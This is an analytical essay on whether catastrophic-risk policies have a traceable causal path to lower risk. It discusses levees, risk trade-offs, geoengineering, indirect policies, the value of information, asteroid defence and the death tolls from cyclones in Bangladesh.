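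*The Intergovernmental Panel On Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would create a body similar to the IPCC. The panel would review research and send recommendations to national delegates, 90% of whom would have to endorse them. The proposal loses its causal path between an endorsed recommendation and a change in national policy. The 90% rule would give each recommendation authority, but it would also let just over 10% of delegates block one, and the countries that would have to change most are the most likely to object. According to the proposal, nobody was known to be working on setting up the panel.

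Reports raise the same problem. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks, and RAND, a research organisation, wrote the assessment. The assessment lowers risk only if somebody uses it to move money, staff or equipment. The act partly addresses this by also calling for a plan to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe and an exercise to test that plan.

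A dispute over AI policy shows how hard it can be to tell whether anyone has achieved an output of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues proposed four milestones in 2024: a classification of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much AI adds to each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to circumstances. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell call these "unworkably vague". They point out that existing work, such as the AI Risk Repository, a public database that classifies the AI risks discussed in the literature, arguably meets them already. They also worry that opponents of regulation could use such goals to delay any policy at all. The criticism applies less to the fourth milestone, which connects research to decisions. Research and attention can lower risk in the way Dafoe described, by helping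 somebody decide well, but their supporters need to name the decision they would improve.

### Paths that break

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans its members from developing, possessing or using nuclear weapons. More than 70 countries have joined, but none of the nine with nuclear weapons has, so the treaty binds only governments that could not start a nuclear war. Its advocates think it can work indirectly, by making the weapons shameful and leading banks and pension funds to stop financing the firms that make them. That could happen, but the risk of nuclear war would fall only if a nuclear power then cut its arsenal, changed its launch orders or became more reluctant to fight.

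A policy can also restrict the right people too late. On the night of 13 March 2020, the US government barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in 26 European countries, to slow the spread of COVID-19. Later genetic studies traced most of New York's early cases to Europe, but by the time the ban began, the virus was already spreading within the city and the outbreak could grow without more infected people arriving.

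Such a ban delays an outbreak less when a city already has more cases. Suppose 1,000 people in a city are infected, cases double every three days, and the ban keeps out 100 more infected people. Without the ban, the outbreak would grow from 1,100 cases instead of 1,000, which puts it only about ten hours ahead. If the city had just ten cases when the ban began, keeping out the same 100 people would delay the outbreak by more than ten days. A ban that starts on the same date everywhere can therefore be too late for one city but early enough for another that the virus has barely reached.

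A policy that forbids what nobody was going to do is harder to recognise, because full compliance looks like success. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to try to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention, ENMOD, then banned the hostile use of such techniques. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential-risk research, Cremer and Kemp (2021) cite the convention as evidence that countries can agree to stop developing a technology, writing that it "seems to have successfully curtailed further research".

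It is doubtful that the convention prevented weather warfare. The Americans had stopped seeding clouds over Vietnam in 1972, and it was never clear how much extra rain they had caused. If armed forces had already lost interest, the convention made little difference. Records showing that officials cancelled a military programme because of the convention would be much better evidence of its effect than the absence of weather wars.

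The Seabed Treaty of 1971 also lacks a clear causal path to lower risk. It bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, where neither superpower was known to be planning to put them, and it doesn't restrict the submarines that carry them through the water above. Supporters of early bans can reply that governments most readily give up a weapon before anyone wants it, and that the ban may hold when somebody later does. If they defend a treaty this way, they should describe the future plan it is meant to prevent.

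Finally, a policy can have an excellent record in ordinary disasters and fail in a catastrophe. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, American states lend each other crews and equipment. This works well after a hurricane, because only a few states are damaged and dozens can help. Suppose each of 50 states has 100 nurses to spare, and each state hit by a disaster needs 500 from outside. If one state is hit, the others can offer 4,900. If 20 are hit, they need 10,000 nurses, but the other 30 states can send only 3,000. A drill with one affected state would succeed without revealing this shortage.

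In the spring of 2020, nearly every state wanted masks and ventilators at once. States could still share some equipment because the outbreak peaked at different times in different places, and California lent 500 ventilators in April. A faster or more uniform pandemic would have left less to share. Three years earlier, the Future of Humanity Institute had identified the general problem that scenario planning focused on modest outbreaks, mostly at a national level. It recommended international exercises for engineered pathogens worse than any natural disease.

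### The levee effect

In 1945 the American geographer Gilbert White described how levees, the embankments that keep rivers off surrounding land, can increase the damage they are meant to prevent. They stop small floods, so people feel safe and build behind them. When a rare flood comes over the top, it reaches more people and buildings, and after years without floods, residents may have forgotten how to prepare. Researchers now call this the *levee effect*. The levee makes the hazard rarer, but people's reaction to it increases exposure and often vulnerability.

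A policy's effect on catastrophes can differ from its effect on average losses. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses on a flood plain. A small flood comes once every ten years on average and costs $10,000 per house. A great flood comes once every 200 years and costs $200,000 per house. Each type costs an average of $1,000 per house per year, so the town loses $2 million a year. A levee that stops every small flood but no great one would halve this to $1 million.

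| | Houses | Average loss per year | Loss in a great flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1,000 | $2 million | $200 million |
| Levee, no growth | 1,000 | $1 million | $200 million |
| Levee, town grows by half | 1,500 | $1.5 million | $300 million |
| Levee, town doubles | 2,000 | $2 million | $400 million |

If the town grows by 50%, it still loses less in an average year than it did before the levee, but its worst disaster is 50% larger. A finance ministry might reasonably approve the levee while a planner concerned with catastrophes opposes it. How much of the growth the levee caused depends on how many of the new houses people would have built on the flood plain anyway.

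Ding, Lin and colleagues tried to measure this for the United States in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023). They combined a national database of levees with decades of annual land-use maps, and compared how fast the built-up area grew before and after the year each levee was finished. After the levee, growth was 62% faster on the protected flood plains and 29% faster in the surrounding counties, which give a rough idea of what would have happened without a levee.

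The gap of 33 percentage points suggests that levees attract building, but it is only an association, since engineers may have built levees where they expected the flood plain to fill up. The national figure also hides a lot of variation. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* shows counties where growth slowed after the levee was built, and reports a stronger effect in the central and western states. Some levees protect farmland that nobody was trying to build on, and others went up around flood plains that towns had already filled.

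A levee can also make people less safe even if nothing new is built behind it. Researchers at UC Davis modelled the Sny Island levee system on the Mississippi, which prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mainly to farming. But up to a third of the homes and 22% of the commercial buildings behind the levee face a higher risk of damage than they would without it, because levee failures are catastrophic. In the models, the levee also raised the water at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 8 feet.

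Laws can have the same effect as embankments. After Hurricane Katrina, the planning scholar Raymond Burby used the term *safe development paradox* for government measures, including flood insurance, that make dangerous land seem fit to build on. Flood maps are another example. In *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, the researcher Sanchez explains that owners inside the high-risk zone face insurance and building requirements that owners just outside it do not. Developers therefore cluster houses just outside the zone, although floods can reach them there too.

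The levee effect isn't universal, and governments can prevent it. Ding and colleagues found that it weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which they attribute to laws that restrict building on flood plains. That seems plausible, although some of the best sites may also have been full by then. Of about 40 English-language case studies on the levee effect and the safe development paradox published by the end of 2023, 30 support the effects, one contradicts them, two are inconclusive, and the rest mention them without testing them directly. In the study that contradicts them, people living below a dam in Brisbane, Australia, remembered earlier floods and kept taking precautions.

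Those case studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. About 40% of them looked only at the hazard or at how much people had built, and more building doesn't always mean more risk. A family that moves behind a levee but raises its floor above the flood level may be safer than one that already lived there. Most of the studies also come from rich countries, where governments are more likely to have the money to maintain a levee.

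### When an easy fix displaces a harder one

People behind a levee who stop preparing for floods show the same moral hazard as hospitals that run down their own stocks because a national stockpile exists. Similarly, governments that have adopted one visible measure against a danger may feel less pressure to take more difficult ones.

Liu and colleagues worry that simple technical fixes, such as expanding the world's capacity to produce vaccines or subsidising technical research on AI safety, could displace harder reforms. They accept that such fixes may be indispensable, and they cite no case in which this displacement has happened.

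Experiments suggest that a small fix can weaken support for a larger one, at least in people's opinions. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein reported in 2019 that people gave less support to a carbon tax when they could also choose to enrol households in green electricity automatically, a small and painless measure. The effect went away when the researchers made clear how little the small measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Anyone who proposes a simple fix could therefore take the easy precaution of stating how much of the risk would remain.

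An easy fix has to lower the chance of a harder reform by quite a lot before it does net harm, and it displaces very little if that reform was unlikely to pass anyway. Suppose that new vaccine factories would cut the risk of a catastrophic pandemic by 10%, and that stricter oversight of laboratories would cut it by 40% but has only a 30% chance of becoming law. If the factories reduce that chance to 20%, the expected loss is 40% of 10 percentage points, or 4 points, so the factories still cut the risk by roughly 6 points on balance. They would do net harm only if they lowered the chance of the stricter law by more than 25 points.

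### Cures that bring their own danger

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener gave the standard account of this problem in *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a book on health and environmental policy. They call the danger that a policy aims at the *target risk*, and any danger that it creates or increases a *countervailing risk*. They then distinguish four kinds of trade-off, according to whether the new danger is of the same type and whether it falls on the same people:

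- *Risk offset* is the same type of harm to the same people, like the deeper and more sudden floods that some families behind the Sny levee face.
- *Risk transfer* is the same type of harm to other people, like the extra water at Hannibal.
- *Risk substitution* is a different harm to the same people, like a medicine's side effects. (This is narrower than the usual sense of substitution, in which an attacker blocked on one route takes another.)
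- *Risk transformation* is a different harm to other people. If a government bans a pesticide that leaves residues on food, for instance, farmers may switch to one that is more poisonous to the workers who spray it.

In 2002, the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected that risk-risk analysis tends to be one-sided, because analysts who look for a policy's hidden dangers often forget to look for its hidden benefits. For example, air filters that a government installs against pandemics also prevent ordinary colds, and a fair comparison would count both benefits.

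Solar geoengineering, which means spraying reflective particles to cool the planet, is the best-known source of countervailing risk in writing on global catastrophes. The particles fall out within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide that causes warming stays in the air for centuries. Somebody therefore has to keep spraying, and if emissions continue, the warming that the particles offset grows. Researchers call the rapid warming after a long interruption *termination shock*. Suppose the particles offset 1.5°C of warming and 1°C of it returns in the first decade after spraying stops. Temperatures would then rise about four times as fast as they do now, leaving farmers and governments much less time to adapt.

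Cremer and Kemp use this case to argue against judging a hazard in isolation. They don't think the spraying would directly cause a global catastrophe. The danger depends on how governments deploy it, how much warming it hides, and whether an eruption, a solar flare or a nuclear war could disable the equipment for a long time.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied to the general worry in a 2018 paper on termination shock. They argued that the cooling would fade slowly enough to give operators some months to restart, and that several countries could keep spare equipment, so an accident or a political quarrel in one country would do little harm. If they are right, the remaining danger comes from events that stop every country's operations at once and for a long time, which are also the events that Cremer and Kemp list. The two papers differ less on the mechanism than on how much weight to give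 a second catastrophe following a first.

The trade-off also depends on how dangerous the warming would have been. Suppose warming has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, and spraying would reduce this to 4%. Suppose also that a long interruption has a 5% chance of happening and would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time. Termination shock then adds about 2 percentage points, for a total of 6%, so spraying is still worthwhile on this measure. It would stop being worthwhile if the chance of a long interruption exceeded 15%. Spraying could also weaken the pressure to cut emissions (moral hazard), which would make any interruption worse.

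### When the response does the harm

Cremer and Kemp want researchers who study existential risk to count the harm that responses do, as the IPCC does for climate change. They complain that existing frameworks leave out this *response risk*. Their most striking example is Bostrom's essay *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom imagines a future technology that lets a small group destroy civilisation, and suggests that preventing this might require constant surveillance of everybody and a police force able to act immediately.

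The causal path in Bostrom's argument is complete, because officials see the dangerous work and stop it, which makes the hazard rarer. But the same surveillance system would let an authoritarian government find and crush any opposition, perhaps permanently. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about AI surveillance, which might catch somebody engineering a pandemic but would also give a totalitarian regime very accurate targets. Since a permanent tyranny could itself count as an existential catastrophe, the policy might prevent one such catastrophe but cause another.

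Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could have bad consequences, and some readers take the essay as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp reject that defence because Bostrom published the essay in a policy journal and presented the idea in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. Whatever Bostrom intended, a government that wanted the cameras for other reasons could quote him to justify them.

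Cremer and Kemp extend the criticism to a more moderate strategy, *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. They doubt anyone can tell years in advance which inventions will be safe, and they see no reason to think that such selective control worldwide would be easier than outright bans.

Their general claim is less well supported. They hold that the field's dominant approach, which favours continued technological progress, is prone to especially high response risk, but they decline to compare it with any alternative. Bans have response risks too. If people could make a banned technology in a small laboratory, a government might need extensive surveillance to enforce the ban, which is the danger Cremer and Kemp started with. Comparing policies fairly means estimating how much intrusion each needs to reduce risk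 by the same amount. Supporters of any such policy can also lower its response risk by specifying who may see the data, who can shut the programme down and when the legal powers expire.

### How common are these failures?

Nobody appears to have measured how often proposals to reduce catastrophic risk fail in these ways. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) describe *The state of global catastrophic risk research* as the first systematic bibliometric review of the field, meaning an analysis of its publications in bulk. The review covers the size of the literature, its topics and the other fields it draws on, but doesn't assess whether the policies that researchers recommend would work.

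Two databases collect many of the proposals. Global Catastrophic Risk Policy's *Policy ideas database* (2022) covers existential risks in general. The think tank Rethink Priorities worked with the researcher Abi Olvera on a database of policies that might reduce catastrophic risk from AI. It started with 443 ideas and rates them from "very low" to "very high" for impact, feasibility, specificity and confidence in the impact rating. Olvera made most of the choices alone, and according to the database's notes, most ratings were quick guesses made without expertise or careful analysis.

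The ratings would reveal only some of the failures in the table. A low specificity score might indicate that a proposal has no stated path. But the database has no column for negative effects, even though its compilers warn that some of the ideas may do more harm than good. A user who sorted the list by impact would therefore get no warning of moral hazard, countervailing risk or response risk. Feasibility scores also can't be compared reliably, because some raters counted the risk of poor implementation under feasibility and others counted it under impact.

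Surveys of experts can miss breaks in the causal path between a policy and developers' behaviour. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI (2024)* asked experts whether particular measures by AI developers would reduce each of several named risks. It told them to assume that the law required the measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of developers' behaviour on risk. But a measure could score highly in such a survey and fail in practice because the law exempts the most dangerous developer or the regulator has no staff.

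Two people could get a better measurement without much difficulty by independently applying the eleven questions to a random sample of 100 ideas from one of the databases and publishing how often they agreed. If 40 of the ideas failed at least one question, the true share in the database would probably be between 30% and 50%. Because the databases usually contain short summaries, the reviewers would have to read the original proposals before concluding that a path was missing.

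## Does every worthwhile policy need a traced path?

Some policies that would fail several of those eleven questions might still be worth adopting. Better forecasting, more competent institutions, trust between states and money for basic research all act indirectly. Their supporters often can't say which catastrophe they would prevent, yet many people who study catastrophic risk want more of them. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much people need to know about a policy's path to lower risk before adopting it.

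### The strict argument

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the argument for strictness in a few lines of their paper on defence layers, although they go on to defend some very indirect policies. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Humanity would have to go extinct in some particular way, such as through a war or a pandemic.
2. The total chance of extinction can therefore fall only if at least one of these particular dangers becomes less likely to cause it.
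3. A danger causes extinction only by getting past prevention, response and resilience.
4. A policy that makes extinction less likely must therefore make at least one of these layers hold more often against at least one danger.

A policy can't make extinction less likely overall unless it makes extinction from at least one particular danger less likely. Humanity can die out only once, so an analyst can count each possible extinction under a single danger, treating a combination such as a war followed by a plague as a danger of its own. The total probability of extinction is then the sum of the probabilities for each danger, and it can't fall unless one of them does. Each of those probabilities is the product c × g × e, which can't fall unless one of its factors does.

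The argument shows that a path must exist, but not that anyone can write it down beforehand. In 2005 the biochemist Katalin Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed that altering one of the building blocks of messenger RNA keeps it from provoking a damaging immune reaction. Weissman had been hoping to make an HIV vaccine, and fifteen years later the discovery helped make two of the main COVID-19 vaccines possible. If a funder had insisted on a complete path in 2005, the researchers would probably have described one that led to a vaccine for HIV rather than for a coronavirus.

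But that funder could have learned something useful by asking how the grant might lower risk. "Faster vaccines against new viruses" would have been a fair description of one possible path, even without naming a virus. And a success picked in hindsight doesn't show how many similar grants failed.

### Small effects on many dangers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues place policies on a spectrum, from those that address one danger to those that reduce risk factors. Asteroid deflection research is at the narrow end. Preventing regional wars is near the broad end, because even a war that never threatens humanity itself can damage the cooperation that many defences need.

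Dafoe compares this with cancer policy, in which reducing smoking can do more good than investing in chemotherapy. The comparison slightly overstates the case for working on risk factors, because doctors have decades of data on smokers and nobody has similar data on how distrust between states affects the risk of a catastrophe.

A small effect on many dangers can equal a large effect on one. If ten dangers each have a 0.2% chance of causing extinction this century, halving one of them removes 0.1 percentage points of risk. A policy that improves relations between the great powers would remove the same amount if it cut each of the ten risks by 5%. However, nobody could observe a 5% fall in such small probabilities, so the policy's supporters couldn't tell if the true reduction were 1% and the benefit a fifth as large.

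Efforts to reduce a risk factor can also backfire. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that closer global coordination may make countries more dependent on one another, which can increase the chance of failures that spread. They leave open whether it is best to work on specific risks, clusters of risks or underlying factors.

Governments can work on underlying causes and on named hazards at the same time. Boyd and Wilson (2025), commenting on a New Zealand government briefing, complain that risk reduction deals with symptoms instead of systemic forces. They also want the government to consider three hazards the briefing left out: large-scale nuclear conflict, large volcanic eruptions and bioengineered pandemics.

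### Expertise before the problem is clear

Dafoe bases his case for indirect work on how little anyone can know in advance. He predicts that any plan for the international control of AI is "almost guaranteed to fail" if it is drafted many years ahead. A workable plan would depend on which countries were competing, what they feared and which parts of AI development governments could control. He still thinks people should try to write such plans, because the attempt prepares them to write a better one when it is needed.

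Dafoe contrasts two views of what a research grant buys. Under the *product model*, it buys a written answer to a specific question. Research on a COVID-19 vaccine fits this model well, because the funder knows what the finished product should do. Under the *field-building model*, the grant mainly helps develop people with expertise, credibility and contacts who can train others. Dafoe estimates that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written answers. This is a personal estimate, made while he was running a research centre in the field.

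His main historical example is nuclear weapons. In 1913 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the danger of an arms race. When governments discussed international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on factors nobody could have planned for in 1913, including espionage, the technical details of building a bomb and the personalities of the negotiators. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer who understood the technology and could get people in power to listen.

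The attempt at international control failed even though those scientists were available. Szilard's foresight also helped to start the American bomb programme. In 1939, fearing Germany would build a bomb first, he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support nuclear research. Experts can speed up a danger as well as restrain it, so a funder needs some idea of what they will do with their knowledge.

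How broad this expertise should be depends on the danger. If the main threat is one AI system far more capable than people, Dafoe would concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it. AI might instead change society as widely as the combustion engine did. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, and no single person could have prevented these by being more careful. If AI's effects are that broad, many different specialists might be useful, and it would be harder to say in advance which would matter.

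### One policy for many hazards

Emergency planners often prepare for several kinds of disaster together, because people who lose their homes need shelter whether the cause was a flood or a fire. This is called an *all-hazards* approach. *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 report by the former Australian official Rumtin Sepasspour from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), extends it to the largest dangers. Sepasspour argues that governments waste opportunities by working on one global risk at a time.

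Sepasspour distinguishes *overarching* policies, which manage global catastrophic risks as a set, from *cross-cutting* policies, which address an issue that several of them share. A national risk assessment is overarching, while stronger infrastructure or better healthcare is cross-cutting. Stauffer and colleagues give some reason to expect such overlaps. They report that hazards likely to escalate have features in common, such as affecting several systems at once and bypassing the usual emergency response.

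Most cross-cutting policies don't need an exemption from tracing. Supporters of a food reserve, for example, can trace a separate path for each catastrophe in which it would help. Overarching policies are harder to trace because they often produce only an output, such as the national risk assessment that the US Congress ordered in 2022.

General plans also tend to become specific ones in practice. The UK government defines resilience broadly enough to include natural hazards, deliberate attacks and disease outbreaks, but each risk on its national list still has a lead department that plans for it. In a report on climate adaptation, SEI (2026) found that official plans increasingly mention systemic risk, while daily decisions are still made hazard by hazard and sector by sector. If every department shares responsibility for a policy, there is a danger that it won't be carried out.

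### Long chains and subjective estimates

Indirect policies usually require more things to go right. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader raised this objection with Christian Ruhl (2023), a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Research first has to raise awareness or attract money for advocacy. Advocates then have to persuade policymakers, who have to act differently in ways that reduce the risk. The reader found this chain of steps reasonable, but saw many points where it could fail and little besides prior beliefs to justify the spending.

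If a chain has five links and each has a 70% chance of holding, the whole chain holds about 17% of the time. At 50% per link, it holds about 3% of the time. Two sensible people who differ by those 20 percentage points on each link therefore differ by more than a factor of five on the whole chain, and there may be no data to settle the disagreement.

Ruhl agreed that such effects are difficult to estimate, and suggested comparing policies with one another instead of judging them in absolute terms. This works best when the policies share most of the links in their paths. A donor can compare two courses for nuclear planners without knowing how likely a nuclear war is, because that probability affects both equally. The method helps much less in comparing such a course with a stock of respirators.

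A policy with several routes to success is less likely to fail than any one of those routes. If a group of experts could try to influence ten decisions, with a 3% chance of success each time, they would have roughly a one in four chance of influencing at least one. But this assumes that the attempts are independent, and a government that ignores the experts once will probably ignore them again.

### When information lowers risk

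Research and forecasting lower risk only if the information they produce would change what somebody does. A worked example shows how much such information can be worth.

A government can afford only one of two policies against the same danger. Each would cut the risk by 40% if its pathway is the main one and by 5% if it isn't, and the two pathways are equally likely to be the main one. If the government chooses without knowing which pathway is the main one, the average cut is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5, or 22.5%. If it knew, it would always get 40%. Knowing therefore adds 17.5 percentage points to the average cut. Decision analysts call this gain the *expected value of perfect information*.

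The value shrinks quickly under less favourable conditions:

| Situation | Average cut without the study | Average cut with it | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, study always right | 22.5% | 40% | 17.5 points |
| Even odds, study right 80% of the time | 22.5% | 33% | 10.5 points |
| Government already 90% sure that A's pathway is the main one, study always right | 36.5% | 40% | 3.5 points |
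| Even odds, but ministers will choose A whatever the study finds | 22.5% | 22.5% | None |

In the last case, the research could be excellent and still prevent nothing. A slow study also leaves the risk at its full level while the government waits for the answer, which the table doesn't show.

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied this kind of reasoning to global catastrophic risk (GCR). He compared tracking and deflecting asteroids, at a cost of $7.5 billion over 30 years, with storing a year's food for all of humanity. He priced the food at $1.8 trillion, assuming 7 billion people and about $0.70 a day for each. Deflection would work only against objects that astronomers can see well in advance, so it would not work against dark comets, which they may not discover until one is already heading for the Earth. Stored food would help after either type of impact, and also after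 a nuclear war.

Barrett gave a range for each uncertain number and ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing different values each time. He then asked which measure removed the most risk per dollar.

| | Nuclear war left out | Nuclear war included |
|---|---|---|
| Better measure on average | Asteroid tracking and deflection | Food stockpile |
| Chance that it really is the better one | 99.9% | 80% |
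| Value of perfect information | $400 million | $2 billion |

Including nuclear war makes the food about 50 times as cost-effective, which changes the recommendation. An analyst who traced only the asteroid pathway would have rejected the stockpile. This is good evidence for Sepasspour's view that governments should consider several dangers together, but it comes from tracing more pathways, so it doesn't support skipping the tracing.

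The dollar figures are less reliable. If nuclear war is left out, better information would change the choice only once in a thousand cases, so by the usual test that information should be worth very little. Barrett's formula can give research a positive value even when the best option stays the same, which may explain much of the $400 million. He calls the example highly idealised, and the inputs are rough. For instance, he assumes that the food would cut the risk from each danger by between 10% and 90%.

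### Finding an asteroid and moving one

Asteroid surveys and deflection missions are both forms of planetary defence, but a survey by itself changes only what people know. For example, 2024 YR4 was briefly the most dangerous asteroid discovered in 20 years, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. Astronomers soon ruled out a collision with the Earth but gave it a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in December 2032. In February 2026 an international team observed it with the James Webb Space Telescope, and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit et al., 2026) reported that it would miss the Moon.

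The European Space Agency (ESA) announced that the risk "has been eliminated". The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4* explains that the telescope's observations narrowed the range of possible positions without changing the asteroid's path. The asteroid was always going to miss, and the 4% chance of impact reflected astronomers' uncertainty about where it was heading.

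A survey can't be expected in advance to lower the estimate. If new observations were certain to settle the matter, they had a 96% chance of reducing the 4% estimate to zero and a 4% chance of raising it to 100%, which still averages 4%. Barrett notes that surveys have often led astronomers to lower their estimates of impact risk, but this means the risk was lower than they had thought, not that the surveys reduced it.

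A survey lowers the actual risk by letting people act on a bad result. If astronomers found 90% of dangerous asteroids in time and deflection worked 80% of the time, the two together would prevent 72% of impacts. Deflection depends on the survey because nobody would otherwise know where to send the spacecraft. Without deflection, the asteroid would still hit, but a warning could save lives by reducing exposure if the asteroid were small enough for people to evacuate the area. A warning alone would not save lives if the asteroid's dust would darken the whole sky.

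ESA's *Hera team congratulates NASA asteroid impactors* (2022) describes how planetary scientists realised early in the century that finding threats was not enough and began to design a deflection test. In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's 11-hour-55-minute orbit by 33 minutes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*.

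DART gave governments an option they could use if a survey found a dangerous asteroid. Business Today's *NASA’s asteroid crash test left a crater* points out that its target, Dimorphos, was never a threat to the Earth. ESA's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in November 2026 to measure its mass and work out how effective the collision was. The results could change how heavy a spacecraft engineers would send against another asteroid, or how early they would launch it. But Dimorphos is only about 150 metres wide. An asteroid a kilometre wide would have roughly 300 times its volume, so DART's success is weak evidence that the same method would prevent a global catastrophe.

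### What supporters of an indirect policy can state

It would be unreasonable to ask for the date and cause of the catastrophe that an indirect policy will prevent. Its supporters can still give at least one plausible path as an example, and identify the decision or defence that the policy would improve:

| Policy | What supporters can reasonably state | What they can't be expected to know |
|---|---|---|
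| Research funding | Whose decisions the results or the trained people could improve | Which project will turn out to matter |
| Forecasting | Who will use the forecast, and what probability would make them act | Whether the event will happen |
| Better institutions | A past decision that the reformed institution would have made differently | What the next crisis will be |
| Trust between states | Several dangers that require cooperation, and the step that distrust blocks | Which danger will come first |

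Ruhl's example of trust-building shows what such a statement might look like. In 2023 he knew of only one unofficial or semi-official dialogue between the United States and China on strategic nuclear issues, and he estimated that another would cost about $250,000 a year. Supporters of a new dialogue couldn't name the crisis in which it would help, but they could say that participants would brief serving officials, who would then be less likely to mistake an exercise or a faulty sensor for an attack, which would reduce the chance of an accidental war. They could also agree that a year in which no serving official accepted a briefing would be a bad sign.

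Supporters should also explain why the policy is more likely to help than to harm. Szilard's letter shows that learning more about a danger can encourage a government to create it, and each side could learn from a dialogue how to deceive the other.

How much evidence a policy needs depends on its cost and the harm it could do. One plausible chain may be enough for a donor considering $250,000 a year for a dialogue. A government considering $1.8 trillion for food should want an estimate for every link, under each of the dangers the food is meant to address. A cheap policy can need just as much scrutiny if it could do serious damage. Pandemic-prevention research on how to make a virus more contagious might cost less than the dialogue, but one accident could start a pandemic.

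## How can anyone tell that a policy lowered the risk of something that has not happened?

Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a government adopts a policy that either halves that chance or does nothing. Twenty years pass without a catastrophe. That outcome was about 90% likely if the policy works and 82% likely if it doesn't, so someone who was 50% confident at the start that it works should now be only 52.5% confident. They would need almost 600 years without a catastrophe to become 95% confident, and many other things would change in that time.

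Comparing the number of catastrophes before and after a policy therefore gives almost no evidence of whether it lowered the risk of a rare one. The alternative is to test separately each step by which the policy is supposed to lower the risk. This method is easiest to check for hazards frequent enough that people can also count the deaths, such as cyclones in Bangladesh.

### Three cyclones in Bangladesh

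Bangladesh lies at the head of the Bay of Bengal, where the funnel-shaped coast piles up the *storm surge*, the seawater that a cyclone drives ashore. Three severe cyclones have hit the country since 1970: Bhola that year, Gorky in 1991 and Sidr in 2007. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues report in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (2012) that deaths fell more than a hundredfold from Bhola to Sidr.

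The death counts are uncertain. UNISDR puts the 1970 toll at 300,000 instead of 500,300. For 1991, *Cyclone Aftermath* (Chowdhury, Choudhury and colleagues) uses a household survey to estimate 9,778 deaths on the island of Kutubdia, about half the government's figure. It applies the same correction to the whole country and arrives at a much lower national total. *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders* (Paul, 2008) gives a slightly lower official toll for 2007. The evacuation rates for 1970 and 1991, and the higher rate for 2007, come from *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* (Alam, 2026), which reviews earlier studies.

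| Cyclone | Higher estimate of deaths | Lower estimate of deaths | Wind speed | Share who evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 500,300 | 300,000 | 223 km/h | Under 1% |
| Gorky, 1991 | 138,958 | 67,226 | 225 km/h | 30.5% |
| Sidr, 2007 | 4,234 | 3,406 | 250 km/h | 33% or 41% |

After the 1970 disaster, the government and the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society set up a Cyclone Preparedness Programme. By 2007 it had more than 42,000 trained volunteers, who warned their neighbours with megaphones and hand sirens. Donors and the government also built cyclone shelters, concrete buildings raised above the expected surge. Alam reports that the number of shelters rose from 44 in 1970 to 2,500 in 2018. Other projects built embankments and replanted mangroves along the coast.

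In their theory of impact, the warnings and shelters prevent drowning without changing the hazard. Forecasters see a storm coming, volunteers warn people, and people leave home and reach a solid building above the water.

### The evidence for each link

The first step worked in 2007, when the government began to warn people five days before Cyclone Sidr arrived and ordered them to evacuate about 27 hours before.

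It is less clear how much the warnings' reach had improved since 1991. Paul surveyed 257 heads of household in 13 villages three months after Sidr, and 78% had heard the warnings. He compares this with about 60% in a survey after the 1991 cyclone, but Chowdhury and colleagues report that nearly three quarters of their respondents heard the warning in 1991. The improvement might be about 18 percentage points or only a few.

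The next link, from hearing a warning to leaving home, is the weakest. Only 33% of the households in Paul's survey evacuated. The rate was 52% among those within a mile of a public shelter and 8% among those farther away. Almost 17% of those who didn't evacuate had set out for a shelter but turned back because it was full or overcrowded.

There is much stronger evidence that solid buildings save lives. *Health-Effects of the 1991 Bangladesh Cyclone* (1993) reports that almost everyone who died in the surveyed households drowned in the surge. Bern, Sniezek and colleagues (1993), in *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991*, found that nearly 22% of people who did not reach a concrete or brick structure died, while everyone who took refuge in one survived. Chowdhury and colleagues recorded eight deaths from overcrowding and suffocation in the 25 shelters they studied, but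 estimated that a fifth more people would have died without the shelters. By that estimate, the shelters prevented about one in six of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

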